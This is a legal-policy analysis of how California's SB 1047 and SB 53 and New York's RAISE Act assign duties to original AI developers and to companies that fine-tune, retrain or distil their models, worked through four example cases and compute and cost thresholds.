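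In practice, the developer would have had to attack the model as a hostile modifier might, for example by training away its refusals or fine-tuning it on dangerous material. The bill did not specify how much fine-tuning the developer had to simulate. Reasonable care would hardly have required testing every imaginable misuse at the full 3×10^25 operations. But cheap attacks are the ones most people can afford, so a developer that skipped them would have had trouble arguing that its testing was reasonable.

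SB 1047's definition of critical harm excluded harms that the developer did not cause or materially enable by creating, storing, using or releasing a model. Calvin gives the example of a bad actor who alters a safe model but could just as easily have built a dangerous one from scratch, in which case the original developer would not be liable. The definition also excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, and harm from a combined product if the covered model had not materially contributed to the product's ability to cause it.

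Under the final text of SB 1047, a modifier that passed the fine-tuning threshold would have needed its own protocol, shutdown capability and annual audit. The original developer would not have had to report incidents involving the modifier's model or shut it down. But before releasing its own model, the original developer would still have had to consider whether someone could use that model to create a dangerous new one. The Assembly committee's description of responsibility as something that "switches over" at the threshold therefore slightly oversimplifies the final text.

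A large modifier would have had to put its protocol and shutdown capability in place before it began fine-tuning, because the bill required developers to do so before they began to train a covered model. A company that expected to use 2×10^25 operations but might continue to 4×10^25 could not safely have waited to see its final total before complying.

Under SB 1047, a developer that had filed a compliance statement for a covered model did not have to file another when it first released its own derivative of that model.

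### Penalties and contracts

The attorney general could seek a civil penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the covered model, and up to 30% for a later violation. That cost was based on average cloud prices at the time of training. The attorney general could seek these penalties only if the violation had caused death, bodily harm, property damage or theft, or had created an imminent threat to public safety. The attorney general could also seek damages and court orders.

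The maximum penalty therefore depended on the cost of the original training. At the price used above, training a model with 3×10^26 operations costs about $620 million, so its developer could have faced a penalty of up to $62 million for a first violation and up to $186 million for a later one. Those limits would have been the same even if the harm came through somebody else's $20,000 fine-tuning.

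The maximum penalty is less certain for a modifier that had become a developer. Suppose it used 3×10^25 operations to fine-tune a model that had taken 1.1×10^26 to train. At the same price, the maximum for a first violation is about $6 million if the computing power "used to train the covered model" means only the modifier's share, and about $29 million if it also includes the original training. The bill's definitions do not settle which reading is right, though it would be harsh to base a modifier's penalty on money that another company spent.

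The bill would have voided any contract term that shifted liability for a violation to someone else in exchange for access to the developer's products. An original developer therefore could not have used its license to make everyone who downloaded the weights cover its penalties. Courts could also have held affiliated companies jointly liable if they had arranged their corporate structure "purposely and unreasonably" to avoid liability and that structure would have frustrated recovery.

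A license could still have prohibited dangerous fine-tuning or required a modifier to keep certain safeguards, because such terms regulate the modifier's conduct without shifting the developer's own liability. Based on the July version, Foley advised developers to make sure that licensees could not retrain a model to give it hazardous capabilities. A contractual promise would have been useful evidence of care, but it would not have replaced technical safeguards, especially for weights that anyone could download.

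### The four cases under SB 1047

The consultancy in case 2 would have had no duties as a developer. The model it started from, trained with 3×10^26 operations, is a covered model if that training also cost more than $100 million, which is very likely at that scale. But the consultancy's fine-tuning cost $20,000 and used 10^22 operations, which is 1/500 of the dollar threshold and 1/3,000 of the compute threshold. The original developer would have remained responsible for testing and safeguards, but would not have had to shut down the consultancy's copy or report incidents involving it, because it does not control that copy.

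The drafting gap makes it unclear whether the consultancy's model is a derivative. If the consultancy sells it as part of a larger program, the entry for copies combined with other software probably covers it. If it sells only the weights, the list does not literally cover the model, though the more sensible reading includes it. The consultancy has no duties in either case, so the question matters only to the original developer.

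In Case 3, the software company's reinforcement learning is well above both thresholds for a modifier, but those thresholds apply only to someone who fine-tunes a covered model. The company's starting model took 8×10^25 operations to train and was never covered.

The state might instead have argued that the finished model took 1.3×10^26 operations in all, at a cost of far more than $100 million. But if later training counted toward 10^26, the consultancy's model would also pass the main test, since it inherits 3×10^26 operations from the original. Every cheap fine-tune of a covered model would then be a covered model, and the separate threshold of 3×10^25 would have no purpose. Even if a court had accepted the combined total, it would have had trouble identifying a developer under the bill, because neither firm had performed more than 10^26 operations itself. The better reading is that neither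 would have had duties for this model. If the original training had been a covered run of 1.1×10^26 operations, the same reinforcement learning would very probably have made the software company a developer. The main doubt would have been whether a model's own graded attempts count as "additional data".

The start-up in case 4 would also have been outside the bill. Every kind of derivative is a copy of a covered model, and the start-up copied no weights. Training on another model's answers is not fine-tuning that model, because it adjusts only the start-up's own weights. The new model would therefore be covered only if it met the thresholds of 10^26 operations and $100 million itself, and its 4×10^24 operations and $8 million cost are far below them. If the start-up had downloaded an open-weight covered model and trained it on the collected answers, it would have been fine-tuning a covered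 model. It would still not have had a developer's duties, because $8 million is below the $10 million floor, though fairly close to it.

Case 1 is the simplest. The employer's fine-tuning would have been far too small to make either the employer or the provider that carried it out a new developer. If the provider's original model was a covered model, the provider would have kept its duties as the original developer. Because the tuned copy stays on the provider's servers, those duties would probably have included shutdown and incident reports, though the same doubt applies about whether a cheap fine-tune is a derivative at all. Using the model to rank job applicants would not have affected the classification.

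## Whether original developers should answer for other people's modifications

SB 1047 would have imposed duties on original developers for copies of their models that other people had modified, including copies the developers could no longer see or switch off. Much of the opposition to the bill in 2024 was about those duties. The dispute mainly concerned open-weight models, because the developer of a closed model can refuse to fine-tune it for a customer and can shut down the fine-tuned version later.

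Most of the companies involved had a stake in the answer. Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm that opposed the bill, wrote that it had invested in nearly 100 AI developers, some of them open-source. Meta, another opponent, published the weights of its Llama models. Anthropic, which eventually gave the bill cautious approval, sells access to closed models, so the duties that worried open-weight developers would have affected it less.

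### The case for duties on the original developer

Supporters of SB 1047 relied heavily on the argument that safety testing should happen before a model's release. A developer cannot recall a model's weights after publishing them, so a test can affect the decision to publish only if it happens beforehand, when nobody else has the model. In a July letter to two investment firms, Wiener (2024), the state senator who wrote the bill, pointed out that the large developers had already promised the White House they would do such testing. The bill would have made it a legal requirement for companies that spent more than $100 million on training a model.

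Testing one original model is also cheaper than testing every model made from it. Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, reportedly hosted more than 900,000 of them by early 2025, and many seem to be modified versions of others (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025, *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*). The consultancy in case 2 spent $20,000 on fine-tuning, and a serious test of whether its model could help someone build a biological weapon might well cost more. As a selling point, the campaign for the bill promised on its web page *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?* that developers of derivative models would have no new duties.

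In a letter of 23 July 2024, Anthropic (2024) argued that an AI developer should answer for misuse even though makers of other general-purpose products do not. If a terrorist plans an attack on a laptop, courts do not hold the manufacturer responsible, because it had no realistic way to prevent the misuse. An AI developer, however, can train its model to refuse to help. Anthropic concluded that developers have a duty to investigate potentially catastrophic uses by others and take reasonable measures against them, and that a developer should share liability if flaws in its safety protocol materially contributed to a catastrophe, even if somebody else partly caused it.

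Wiener also denied that SB 1047 would create much new liability. Anyone harmed by a model could already sue its developer, large or small, under ordinary tort law, which covers compensation for injuries. Only the attorney general could sue under the bill.

Some supporters doubted that the industry would act without a law. Teri Olle, director of Economic Security California Action, one of the bill's three sponsors, said that AI companies would not put the public interest above their profits, according to GovTech. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio expected the bill to encourage safety research and called it "a positive and reasonable step" (Bengio 2024). He published his endorsement on the day a committee approved the final major amendments.

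### The case against

Opponents replied that a developer cannot know what other people will do with a general-purpose tool. The Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li (2024) wrote in an opinion article for *Fortune* that developers cannot predict every use of their models, and that a law punishing them for failing to do so would make them act defensively. Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024), three organizations that build or host open software and models, compared the developer to the maker of a word processor, who cannot guarantee that nobody will use it to write a ransom note. They accepted that responsibility for safety is shared but wanted the law to divide it according to what each party could do. The AI researcher Andrew Ng made a similar objection in *Blenders Versus Bombs, or Why California's Proposed AI Law is Bad for Everyone*.

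A coalition of industry groups complained in a May letter, published by the software trade association SIIA (2024), that developers might be liable for uses "over which they have no control". Meta objected that nobody had yet worked out what a developer should test for. Its deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, wrote that the bill would create "a mandate to meet standards that don't exist", according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*.

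Several opponents predicted that developers would stop publishing weights to protect themselves. House Science Committee Democrats told Wiener that this would be the natural response to the bill. It would have mostly hurt people who had no part in developing the original model. Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* noted that many start-ups use open-weight models because they cannot afford to train their own. Li made the same point about university researchers and students.

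Andreessen Horowitz argued that technology regulation has usually applied to products companies offer to consumers, not to research or publication, and that federal law already makes it a crime to build biological weapons or carry out large cyberattacks. On this view, the law should punish people who misuse a model and regulate businesses that sell products built on it, since they are closer to the harm than the original developer.

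Some of the firm's other claims were mistaken. It wrote that anyone who modified a covered model "in any way" would be subject to the law, but the clause it cited concerned the original developer's duties, not modifiers'. It also warned that three existing models already exceeded 3×10^25 operations. Those models used that much compute when they were trained from scratch, whereas the bill's figure applied to fine-tuning a covered model.

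### The disagreement underneath the analogies

The laptop and word processor comparisons are about preventing misuse. Anthropic's reply, that a developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, works well for closed models. It is weaker for open-weight models, because people who have the weights can often remove the safeguards at low cost. The original developer then has two main ways to prevent serious misuse, which are to try to keep dangerous abilities out of the model or to withhold the weights.

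The bill was intended to stop some of the releases that opponents warned it would stop. According to the campaign's web page, a developer could publish any covered model after testing it and reasonably concluding that it lacked certain highly hazardous capabilities. If the developer found those capabilities, it was supposed to hold the model back or make it safer.

The main disagreement was over whether companies would withhold harmless models. If the legal standard is vague and the penalty large, a cautious company may do so because it cannot be sure how a court would judge its tests. Nobody could measure in 2024 how often this would happen, and it depended heavily on the bill's wording, which the amendments changed.

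### What the amendments resolved

| Objection | Change to the bill | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| A developer cannot shut down copies in other people's hands | Shutdown duty only for models the developer controls | No way to stop published weights that prove dangerous |
| "Reasonable assurance" of safety is vague and too demanding | A duty of reasonable care | No settled tests to show what care requires |
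| Small modifiers might acquire duties | A permanent $10 million floor for fine-tuning | Duties on the original developer concerning cheap modifications |
| Heavy fine-tuning creates what is really somebody else's model | Transfer of a developer's duties to the modifier above the threshold | A duty to consider before release whether others could build a dangerous new model |
| The state could punish a company before any harm | Penalties only after harm or an imminent threat | Court orders before harm |
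| The law should regulate uses | None | The whole objection |

The shutdown duty caused the most confusion. Li warned that a "kill switch" would make people afraid to build on downloaded models in case somebody deleted them. Marcus, in *Dear Fei-Fei*, replied that the duty did not apply to open models outside the original developer's control. Wiener had written in July that a recent amendment made this "crystal clear", but it was less clear than he thought. Andreessen Horowitz noticed that the text at the time limited the duty to models "controlled by" the developer only for derivatives, not for the covered model itself. The omission probably mattered little, since the bill counted even an unmodified downloaded copy as a derivative. The August amendments added the missing words.

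Not all supporters liked this exemption. The blogger thezvi observed that it excused open models from a rule that applied to closed ones, although being unable to shut down every copy is one thing that can make an open model unsafe.

The change to reasonable care addressed an objection from Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face that a developer acting in good faith could not identify tests that would give "reasonable assurance" about models other people might make. Reasonable care is the ordinary standard in negligence law and requires a developer to act as a careful developer would. A developer could meet it even if someone misused its model. But judges normally decide what is reasonable partly by looking at accepted practice, and there was little of it in 2024.

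According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #40*, the August amendments responded partly to Anthropic. On 21 August, Anthropic (2024) told the governor that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. It welcomed the prospect that developers might share responsibility for foreseeable downstream risks, and that the quality of their safety protocols would affect their liability. It still worried that the attorney general could seek court orders to enforce the entire bill before any harm occurred. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), Wiener cited the $10 million threshold and the "controlled by" limits as evidence that he had listened to the open-source community.

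The changes did not persuade the open-source community. On 30 August, the day after the bill passed, Mozilla (2024) still warned of "serious harms" to it. In an interview for Stanford Law School's *Is a “Rogue AI” Catastrophe Coming?*, the law professor Mark Lemley agreed that the changes had reduced the damage to open-source developers but thought compliance would still be a significant burden, because they cannot track what others do to their code or guarantee an effective off switch. By then the bill no longer required an off switch for published copies, but it still required reasonable care to make a modified model's actions traceable to it, and tracking modified models would be difficult.

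In another letter, dated 19 August, House Science Committee Democrats acknowledged the improvements but called AI safety "fundamentally an unsolved technical challenge" and thought the state should wait for better standards. Anthropic largely agreed with their view of the science, but thought the state should let companies write their own protocols and hold them responsible if a bad protocol contributed to a disaster.

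### The veto

Governor Newsom's veto message does not mention open weights, fine-tuning or derivatives, so it is a mistake to cite the veto as a decision that original developers should not answer for other people's modifications.

Newsom's main complaints were that the bill used size to measure danger and did not account for how people use a system. These complaints have some bearing on who should answer for modifications, but they support different answers. A law based on use would tend to put duties on the business that builds or operates a particular product, as Colorado's laws do. Newsom also warned about smaller, specialized models, which a modifier may well have made by fine-tuning or distillation. He called for severe and enforceable consequences for "bad actors", which is close to what Andreessen Horowitz wanted. These arguments don't settle who is responsible when one firm publishes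 a powerful model, another removes its safeguards, and a criminal uses the result.

Newsom did agree with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He thought a state law might be justified if Congress did nothing, provided it rested on "empirical evidence and science". In *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), the bill's sponsors (Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice, and Economic Security California Action) called the veto a setback for responsible AI development around the world.

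### Evidence since 2024

Original developers now seem able to anticipate at least some modifications. Before OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b in August 2025, its researchers fine-tuned the larger model as a hostile modifier might, making it as capable as they could in biology and cyberattacks, and then tested it. OpenAI reported that even this version did not reach the "High" capability level in its safety policy, and that the model added little to what people could already do with other open-weight models.

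This is roughly the testing that SB 1047 would have required, and a company did it voluntarily and then released the weights. But it is only one case, and the company has far more money and expertise than most. The test covered two kinds of danger and used the methods known in 2025. The weights will still be available when modifiers have better methods, and the developer cannot undo the release then. Li was right that nobody can predict every use, but a developer can predict some of the worst ones and test for them.

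Developers also know that further fine-tuning can compromise a published model's protections. DeepSeek's researchers acknowledged this in their 2025 *Nature* paper on R1. A large developer would now find it hard to argue that such a modification was unforeseeable.

Original developers have more options when their models are closed. By March 2025, according to Williams and colleagues, many claimed to monitor customers' activity, limited how much customers could fine-tune, and left a safety margin in their assessments for later improvements. Some tested how a model performed when connected to software that let it act as an agent. Monitoring and limits on fine-tuning depend on keeping the model on the developer's own servers, so they have little effect on open-weight models.

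Neither side of the argument had much evidence of actual harm from modified models. Williams and colleagues found verifiable examples "surprisingly scarce" and suggested this may be because it is hard to prove that a particular modification caused a particular harm. Reporters also tend to describe misuse of an AI product without asking whether anyone had modified its model.

The prediction that legal duties would end open releases is still largely untested. SB 1047 never took effect. SB 53 is in force, but it lacks the part of SB 1047 that open-weight developers feared, a general duty of reasonable care over what other people do with a model. Even if those developers have kept publishing weights under SB 53, that does not show they would have done so under SB 1047.

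Companies also have their own reasons to keep a model closed. In July 2025, two months before Newsom signed SB 53, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that the company would have to be careful about what it chose to open-source. Even if open releases fell sharply after a law took effect, researchers would need to compare the fall with what companies were already planning before attributing it to the law.

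### Other ways to divide the duties

Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford compare the main options that fall between holding the original developer fully responsible for other people's modifications and not holding it responsible at all. They wrote about the European Union and the United Kingdom, but American states face the same choices.

A law could put duties directly on modifiers whose changes are large enough. Anthropic suggested in its July 2024 letter that fine-tuning should create a new covered model when it cost more than $10 million or 10% of the cost of the original, whichever was greater. For the model in case 2, which cost about $620 million to train at the late-November price of computing power, that threshold would be $62 million. The final bill's threshold of 3×10^25 operations would have cost the same at that price. For a model that cost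 ten times as much, Anthropic's threshold would rise to $620 million and the bill's would not change, so Anthropic's rule would have left the original developer responsible for much larger modifications. It would also have required modifiers to know what the original had cost.

Placing duties directly on modifiers lets a regulator act against the firm that made the dangerous change, and lets well-meaning modifiers know what is required of them. But the state then has many more companies to supervise, and compliance costs burden start-ups more than large firms. Williams and colleagues also doubt that every modifier could carry out these duties properly. Someone who tunes a closed model through the provider's service may not know enough about it to find the risks, and may weaken a safeguard by accident. A high threshold exempts most of these firms but misses cheap modifications. The improvements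 that Williams and colleagues cite typically cost less than 1% of what the original training cost.

A legislature could instead require the original developer to do more, such as test for dangerous modifications, vet customers before they tune a model, or prohibit fine-tuning beyond some limit unless the developer makes further checks. Williams and colleagues give 10% of the original training compute as an example limit. This approach keeps the number of regulated companies small and builds on what some of them already do. But it encourages developers to watch their customers closely and to forbid harmless changes. A company could also use a subsidiary to do fine-tuning that the law barred it from doing itself, unless the law treated the two as one. And if a modifier did something dangerous anyway, the regulator might have no power to stop it.

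A milder duty would require the original developer to tell modifiers about the model's abilities and limitations. The developer could also warn them which changes were likely to make the model unsafe. Sharing this information is fairly easy to do and works for both open and closed models. It mostly helps people who want to avoid harm, and would not deter anyone who intended to cause it.

The remaining option is to leave the matter to negligence law, perhaps with official guidance on good practice. Courts would decide after an accident whether the original developer, the modifier or both had failed to take reasonable care. No legislature would need to predict which modifications were dangerous, and no company would have to prepare for risks that never materialized. But the victim would have to show what went wrong inside a model that other people built and changed, which could be very difficult.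 Courts also develop rules slowly. And the threat of a lawsuit deters a small modifier less than it should, because a firm with a few million dollars cannot pay for a catastrophe.

Wiener and Andreessen Horowitz disagreed about how much protection negligence law already gives. The firm argued that contracts between developers and users usually prevent negligence claims for purely financial loss. That fairly describes many commercial disputes, but it is less relevant to the disasters SB 1047 covered. People injured by a weapon or an attack on the power grid have suffered more than financial loss, and most have no contract with the developer.

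Williams and colleagues recommend a combination. Governments should publish voluntary guidance now, and any law on original developers should require them to consider how others might modify their models. Governments should also watch for harm from modified models and be ready to put duties on some of the people who make them. To choose which ones, the paper sketches a test:

1. If the original model is outside the regulated group, the modifier has no duties.
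2. If the modifier has knowingly changed the model's safeguards in a significant way, it has duties.
3. If it has not, it still has duties if it has other reasons to believe that its change may have created an unacceptable risk. Reasons might include a warning from the original developer, much better performance on dangerous tasks, or a large amount of computing power.

A modifier with duties would have to register with the authorities and show either that its changes had not raised the risk to an unacceptable level or that it had dealt with the risk. The paper suggests initially setting the amount of computing power that triggers these duties very high, perhaps at 10% of the threshold that defines a regulated model. If that threshold is 10^26 operations, modifiers would have duties starting at 10^25, which would cost about $21 million at the late-November price.

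Under this test, the consultancy in case 2 would have no duties if it tuned its model to draft contracts and left the safeguards in place. If it deliberately removed them, it would have to register, even though it had spent only $20,000. SB 1047 would not have treated the consultancy as a developer in either situation. A criminal would presumably not register, but the state would then have grounds to act before anyone used the model.

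The software company in case 3 would have no duties under the test, even though its reinforcement learning used five times the suggested amount of computing power. Its starting model was never in the regulated group, so the classification stops at the first step, as it would have under SB 1047.

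## SB 53 and the RAISE Act: when a modifier is a frontier developer

Unlike SB 1047, SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act have no separate threshold for fine-tuning. A modifier has duties under them only if it meets the general definition of a frontier developer, which the drafters evidently wrote with companies that train their own models in mind. On the better reading, a modifier meets that definition only if it uses, or plans to use, more than 10^26 operations of its own. That would cost about $207 million at the late-November price, so hardly any modifier would qualify. But the wording allows a much wider reading, under which a $20,000 fine-tune could be enough, and at least one law firm has advised clients to count computing power that way.

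### The model's total and the developer's total

The two statutes define the model and the developer separately. SB 53's enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with "a quantity of computing power greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations". That quantity includes the computing for "the original training run" and for "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning ..." that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model".

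A frontier developer is a person who "has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model". The definition covers only models for which "the person has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the threshold for a frontier model.

New York copied both definitions. In the official text of the amendment, from the New York State Senate (2026), only the cross-reference is different.

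When a company trains a model from scratch, the total operations used to train the model are the same as the company's own total. The two totals differ when one firm builds on another's model. The consultancy in case 2 used only about 10^22 of its model's 3×10^26 operations, and the software company in case 3 used 5×10^25 of 1.3×10^26.

Both of these modified models are probably frontier models, because the counting rule refers to "a preceding foundation model" without requiring that the same company trained it. A modifier might still argue that its product is no longer a foundation model, since a foundation model must be designed for generality of output. That argument could work for a tool that only extracts dates from contracts, but it is much less convincing if the product can still do most of what the original could.

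### Whose computing power counts

The phrase "the person has used" is the best evidence that a modifier must reach the threshold by itself. In ordinary English, the consultancy did not use 3×10^26 operations, because another company used nearly all of them. The policy analyst Neil Chilson read the bill this way in *More on SB 53* (2025), shortly before it passed. He concluded that firms fine-tuning other people's models had no obligations under it, and that a company with more than $500 million in revenue could avoid becoming a large frontier developer by licensing a model and customizing it.

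A reader replied in the comments that the bill contained no such exemption, and asked why a fine-tuner's total should leave out the original training run. The objection has some basis in the text, because the definition of a frontier developer borrows its threshold from the definition of a frontier model, which counts the original run. If the counting rule comes with the threshold, anyone who fine-tunes a model above 10^26 operations is treated as having used the whole total. Nelson Mullins' *California SB 53*, a law firm guide, similarly advises companies to list every foundation model they have "trained, fine-tuned, or modified", estimate the cumulative computing power, and compare that with 10^26. It includes no separate step for asking who used the computing power.

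One argument against letting a modifier inherit the original model's compute total is that it would make the condition about what the person "has used, or intends to use" redundant. If training any part of a frontier model were enough, the definition could have stopped after "a frontier model". This argument is weaker than it looks, because an unfinished model has no final total. The definition therefore needs "intends to use" to cover developers who are still training, and "has used" may be there only to match.

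The drafting history may explain the overlap. Chilson quotes the definition as covering a person who has trained "a foundation model", but the enacted text has "a frontier model". If he was quoting an earlier draft accurately, only the condition about the person originally set the threshold, and it concerned that person's own computing. That condition would have become partly redundant when the drafters changed "foundation" to "frontier".

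The consequences are a better argument against modifiers inheriting the total. Chilson cites a count of around 9,100 US companies with sales above $500 million in 2024. If modifiers inherit the total, any of these companies that lightly fine-tuned a downloaded frontier model would become a large frontier developer, required to publish a safety framework and subject to penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A two-person firm that spent $50 on fine-tuning would have to report critical safety incidents to the state. That is hard to reconcile with the legislature's finding in SB 53 that it should track the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier".

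The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for an 11 September hearing, also supports the narrower reading. It describes the bill's main targets as developers "who harness an extraordinarily high amount of compute power". It then mentions "developers who only reach the compute threshold", which suggests that the developer, not just the model, has to reach the threshold.

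The drafting history and SB 53's rule of construction are less helpful. Senator Wiener wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, but only SB 1047 gave modifiers their own threshold. He may have decided to leave modifiers out of SB 53, or thought the cumulative count made a separate threshold unnecessary. SB 53 also tells courts to construe it liberally to achieve its purposes, and the attorney general could cite that instruction to support the wider reading. But the bill's findings include sparing smaller companies among those purposes, which favors the narrower reading. New York's legislature did not copy that finding, so the argument for the narrower reading is somewhat weaker there.

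A court would probably require the modifier to have used the computing power itself, but the question may not be settled. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) advises companies that fine-tune, retrain or otherwise materially modify frontier models to assess whether the law covers them. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) excludes companies that only use, deploy, license, host or build applications on other developers' models, but does not mention fine-tuning in that list. In November 2026, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) still listed which companies the law should cover among the choices California faced in implementing it.

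### When a modifier takes a model past the threshold

If the modifier had to reach 10^26 operations by itself, neither the original developer nor the software company in case 3 would be a frontier developer, even though the finished model is a frontier model. Nobody would have to publish a transparency report for it or report an incident. A legislature that expressly counted reinforcement learning toward the total is unlikely to have intended this.

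A court could avoid the gap by treating the company that takes a model past 10^26 operations as the one that trained a frontier model, and by counting all of the model's training compute toward that company's total. The consultancy would still have no duties, because the model it modified was already above the threshold. This compromise makes good sense as policy, but the condition about the person makes no exception for the company that takes a model past the threshold, and the software company has still not used 10^26 operations. Cooley points out that later training could push a model across the threshold even if the initial run did not, but does not discuss what happens when two companies do the work.

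The company's plans also matter, because the definition includes computing power that a person "intends to use". If the company intends to add another 6×10^25 operations to the same model next year, its own total would be 1.1×10^26, which makes it a frontier developer on any of these readings. It might have that status from the day it starts training under such a plan. Budgets and training schedules would be the obvious evidence of its intent.

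The narrower reading also gives companies a reason to split a project. SB 53 adds an affiliate's revenue to the developer's own but has no similar rule for computing power. A parent company could use 8×10^25 operations and its subsidiary another 5×10^25, and each would formally be below the threshold. New York's law partly addresses this, because its definition of a "person" includes a "group of persons acting in concert". SB 1047 had the same phrase, but SB 53's definitions omit it. The phrase would help against a parent and subsidiary that planned the split, but it would not cover the software company in case 3, which only downloaded a published file.

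### What a frontier developer has to do

Both states divide the duties into two levels.

| Duty | Who has it | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic transparency report | Every frontier developer | Before or at deployment | Same |
| Critical safety incident report | Every frontier developer | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a determination, or from facts that support a reasonable belief |
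| Warning of imminent death or serious injury | Every frontier developer | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| No materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Every frontier developer | Yes | Yes |
| Protection for employees who report dangers | Every frontier developer | Yes | No such provision |
| Published safety framework, which the developer must follow | Large only | Yes | Yes |
| Summaries of risk assessments in the transparency report | Large only | Yes | Yes |
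| Summaries of risk from internal use | Large only | Every three months, or on the developer's own reasonable schedule | Every three months, or on a schedule the state accepts |
| Registration and a share of the regulator's costs | Large only | No | Yes |
| Civil penalty | Large only | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |

The basic transparency report must contain the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the model's release date, the languages and types of output it supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on its use. A developer can include all this in the model card it would probably publish anyway.

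The $500 million revenue threshold for the heavier duties includes affiliates' revenue, and the revenue need not come from AI. A retailer's small software subsidiary could therefore be a large frontier developer if it met the compute test. A modifier below the threshold should recheck its status whenever a larger company buys it.

As the Carnegie Endowment explained in October 2025, most of SB 53's requirements apply only if a company meets both thresholds, and so do its penalties. A frontier developer with $300 million in revenue that fails to publish a transparency report has broken the law, but neither statute provides a civil penalty for it. In California, though, employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents can still sue a smaller company for retaliation, and a court can order temporary relief and award attorney's fees.

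### What counts as "substantially modified"

A "substantially modified version" of a frontier model requires a new transparency report, but neither statute defines the term. A large frontier developer has to explain in its safety framework how it decides that a change is substantial, so in effect it writes the test it must comply with. Smaller frontier developers have no framework, and so no public test. Nelson Mullins recommends that companies define the term in their internal policy, and says the definition might cover fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and structural changes.

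Computing power would be an easy but poor measure, since even the consultancy's small fine-tune could remove a model's refusals. It would be more useful to run the same tests for dangerous abilities on both versions and check whether the new one still refuses what the old one refused. If either result changes noticeably, the developer should publish a new report.

Chilson also asked, "modified by whom?" He worried that an original developer might owe a new report whenever a stranger, even an anonymous one, altered its model. He proposed a sentence to rule this out. The enacted text does not include that sentence and probably doesn't need it, because the duty arises when a frontier developer deploys the modified version, meaning that it makes that version available to a third party. If a stranger fine-tunes an open-weight model and uploads the result to another website, the original developer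 has not deployed the modified version.

Fine-tuning through a provider's service is less straightforward. In case 1, the provider trains the modified version and makes it available to the employer, which fits the definition of deployment. If the provider is a frontier developer and every customer's fine-tune counted as a substantial modification, it might have to produce thousands of reports a year. A sensible provider would set its threshold for a substantial modification well above ordinary customization, but still include any service that lets customers switch off safeguards.

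An original developer may also have to report an incident that involves somebody else's modified copy. Both states require developers to report critical safety incidents "pertaining to" their frontier models, but neither specifies whether a copy that someone else has fine-tuned is still the developer's model. Critical safety incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk, which includes risks that the developer's deployment of a frontier model materially contributes to. If a modified copy helped someone build a weapon that caused mass casualties, the safer course for a frontier developer that had published the weights would be to report it. Critical safety incidents also include unauthorized modification of a model's weights that results in death or injury. Fine-tuning that violates the model's license might be unauthorized, though fine-tuning that the license permits plainly is not.

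These are only reporting duties. SB 53 does not impose downstream liability on original developers, as Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* notes.

### New York's remaining differences

A modifier that turned out to be a frontier developer would find New York's shorter deadline of 72 hours difficult to meet. It may not know how the original developer trained the model, and the 72 hours can start before it has established what happened, as soon as it has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. Because the modifier can file an amended report later, it should send what it has and continue investigating.

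New York's rulemaking power may matter more in the long run. California's Office of Emergency Services can make rules about which federal reporting standards may substitute for the state's, but it has no general power to interpret SB 53. New York's new office, part of the Department of Financial Services, can adopt whatever rules it needs to implement the RAISE Act and can consider additional reporting requirements. It could specify whose computing power counts or what makes a modification substantial. A court might reject a rule that plainly contradicted the act's definitions, but the office has some discretion on the disputed points.

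New York's AI oversight office is unlikely to have reached such details yet. It hired its first full-time employee only in September (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). By mid-November it had opened registration for large frontier developers, who must register by 1 January 2027, and the attorney general had announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). A high-revenue modifier whose classification is unclear could write to the office for its view before the registration deadline.

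The registration section requires only large frontier developers to file disclosure statements, but its penalty is worded more loosely. It sets a penalty of $1,000 a day for "any person" who develops, deploys or operates "a large frontier model" without a current statement, and the act does not define a large frontier model. A modifier could read this to include anyone who runs a big model, but the penalty applies to a failure to file what the section requires.

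New York also allows a large frontier developer to argue that another person was responsible for a harm. An original developer could use this provision to blame a modifier who removed the model's safeguards. It would help much less with a failure to file a report, because it concerns responsibility for harm. SB 53 has no equivalent provision. New York also exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state when they do academic research on AI models, so a university laboratory there could fine-tune a frontier model for research without having to consider these rules.

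### New York's distillation clause

The RAISE Act that the governor signed in December 2025 had two definitions of a frontier model. According to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), a model qualified if its training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in computing power, or if someone produced it by "knowledge distillation" from such a model at a compute cost above $5 million. The act defined knowledge distillation as a supervised learning technique that uses a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one with "similar or equivalent capabilities".

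This made New York's original act the only measure here that covered a model because it had learned from another model, whether or not the developer had copied any weights.

The duties fell only on a "large developer", meaning a person who had trained at least one frontier model and had spent more than $100 million in total on computing power for frontier models. The start-up in case 4 would therefore have had no duties even under the 2025 text. Its model might well have been a frontier model, but the start-up had spent only $8 million. In practice, the clause mostly covered smaller models from companies that had already spent a great deal on large ones.

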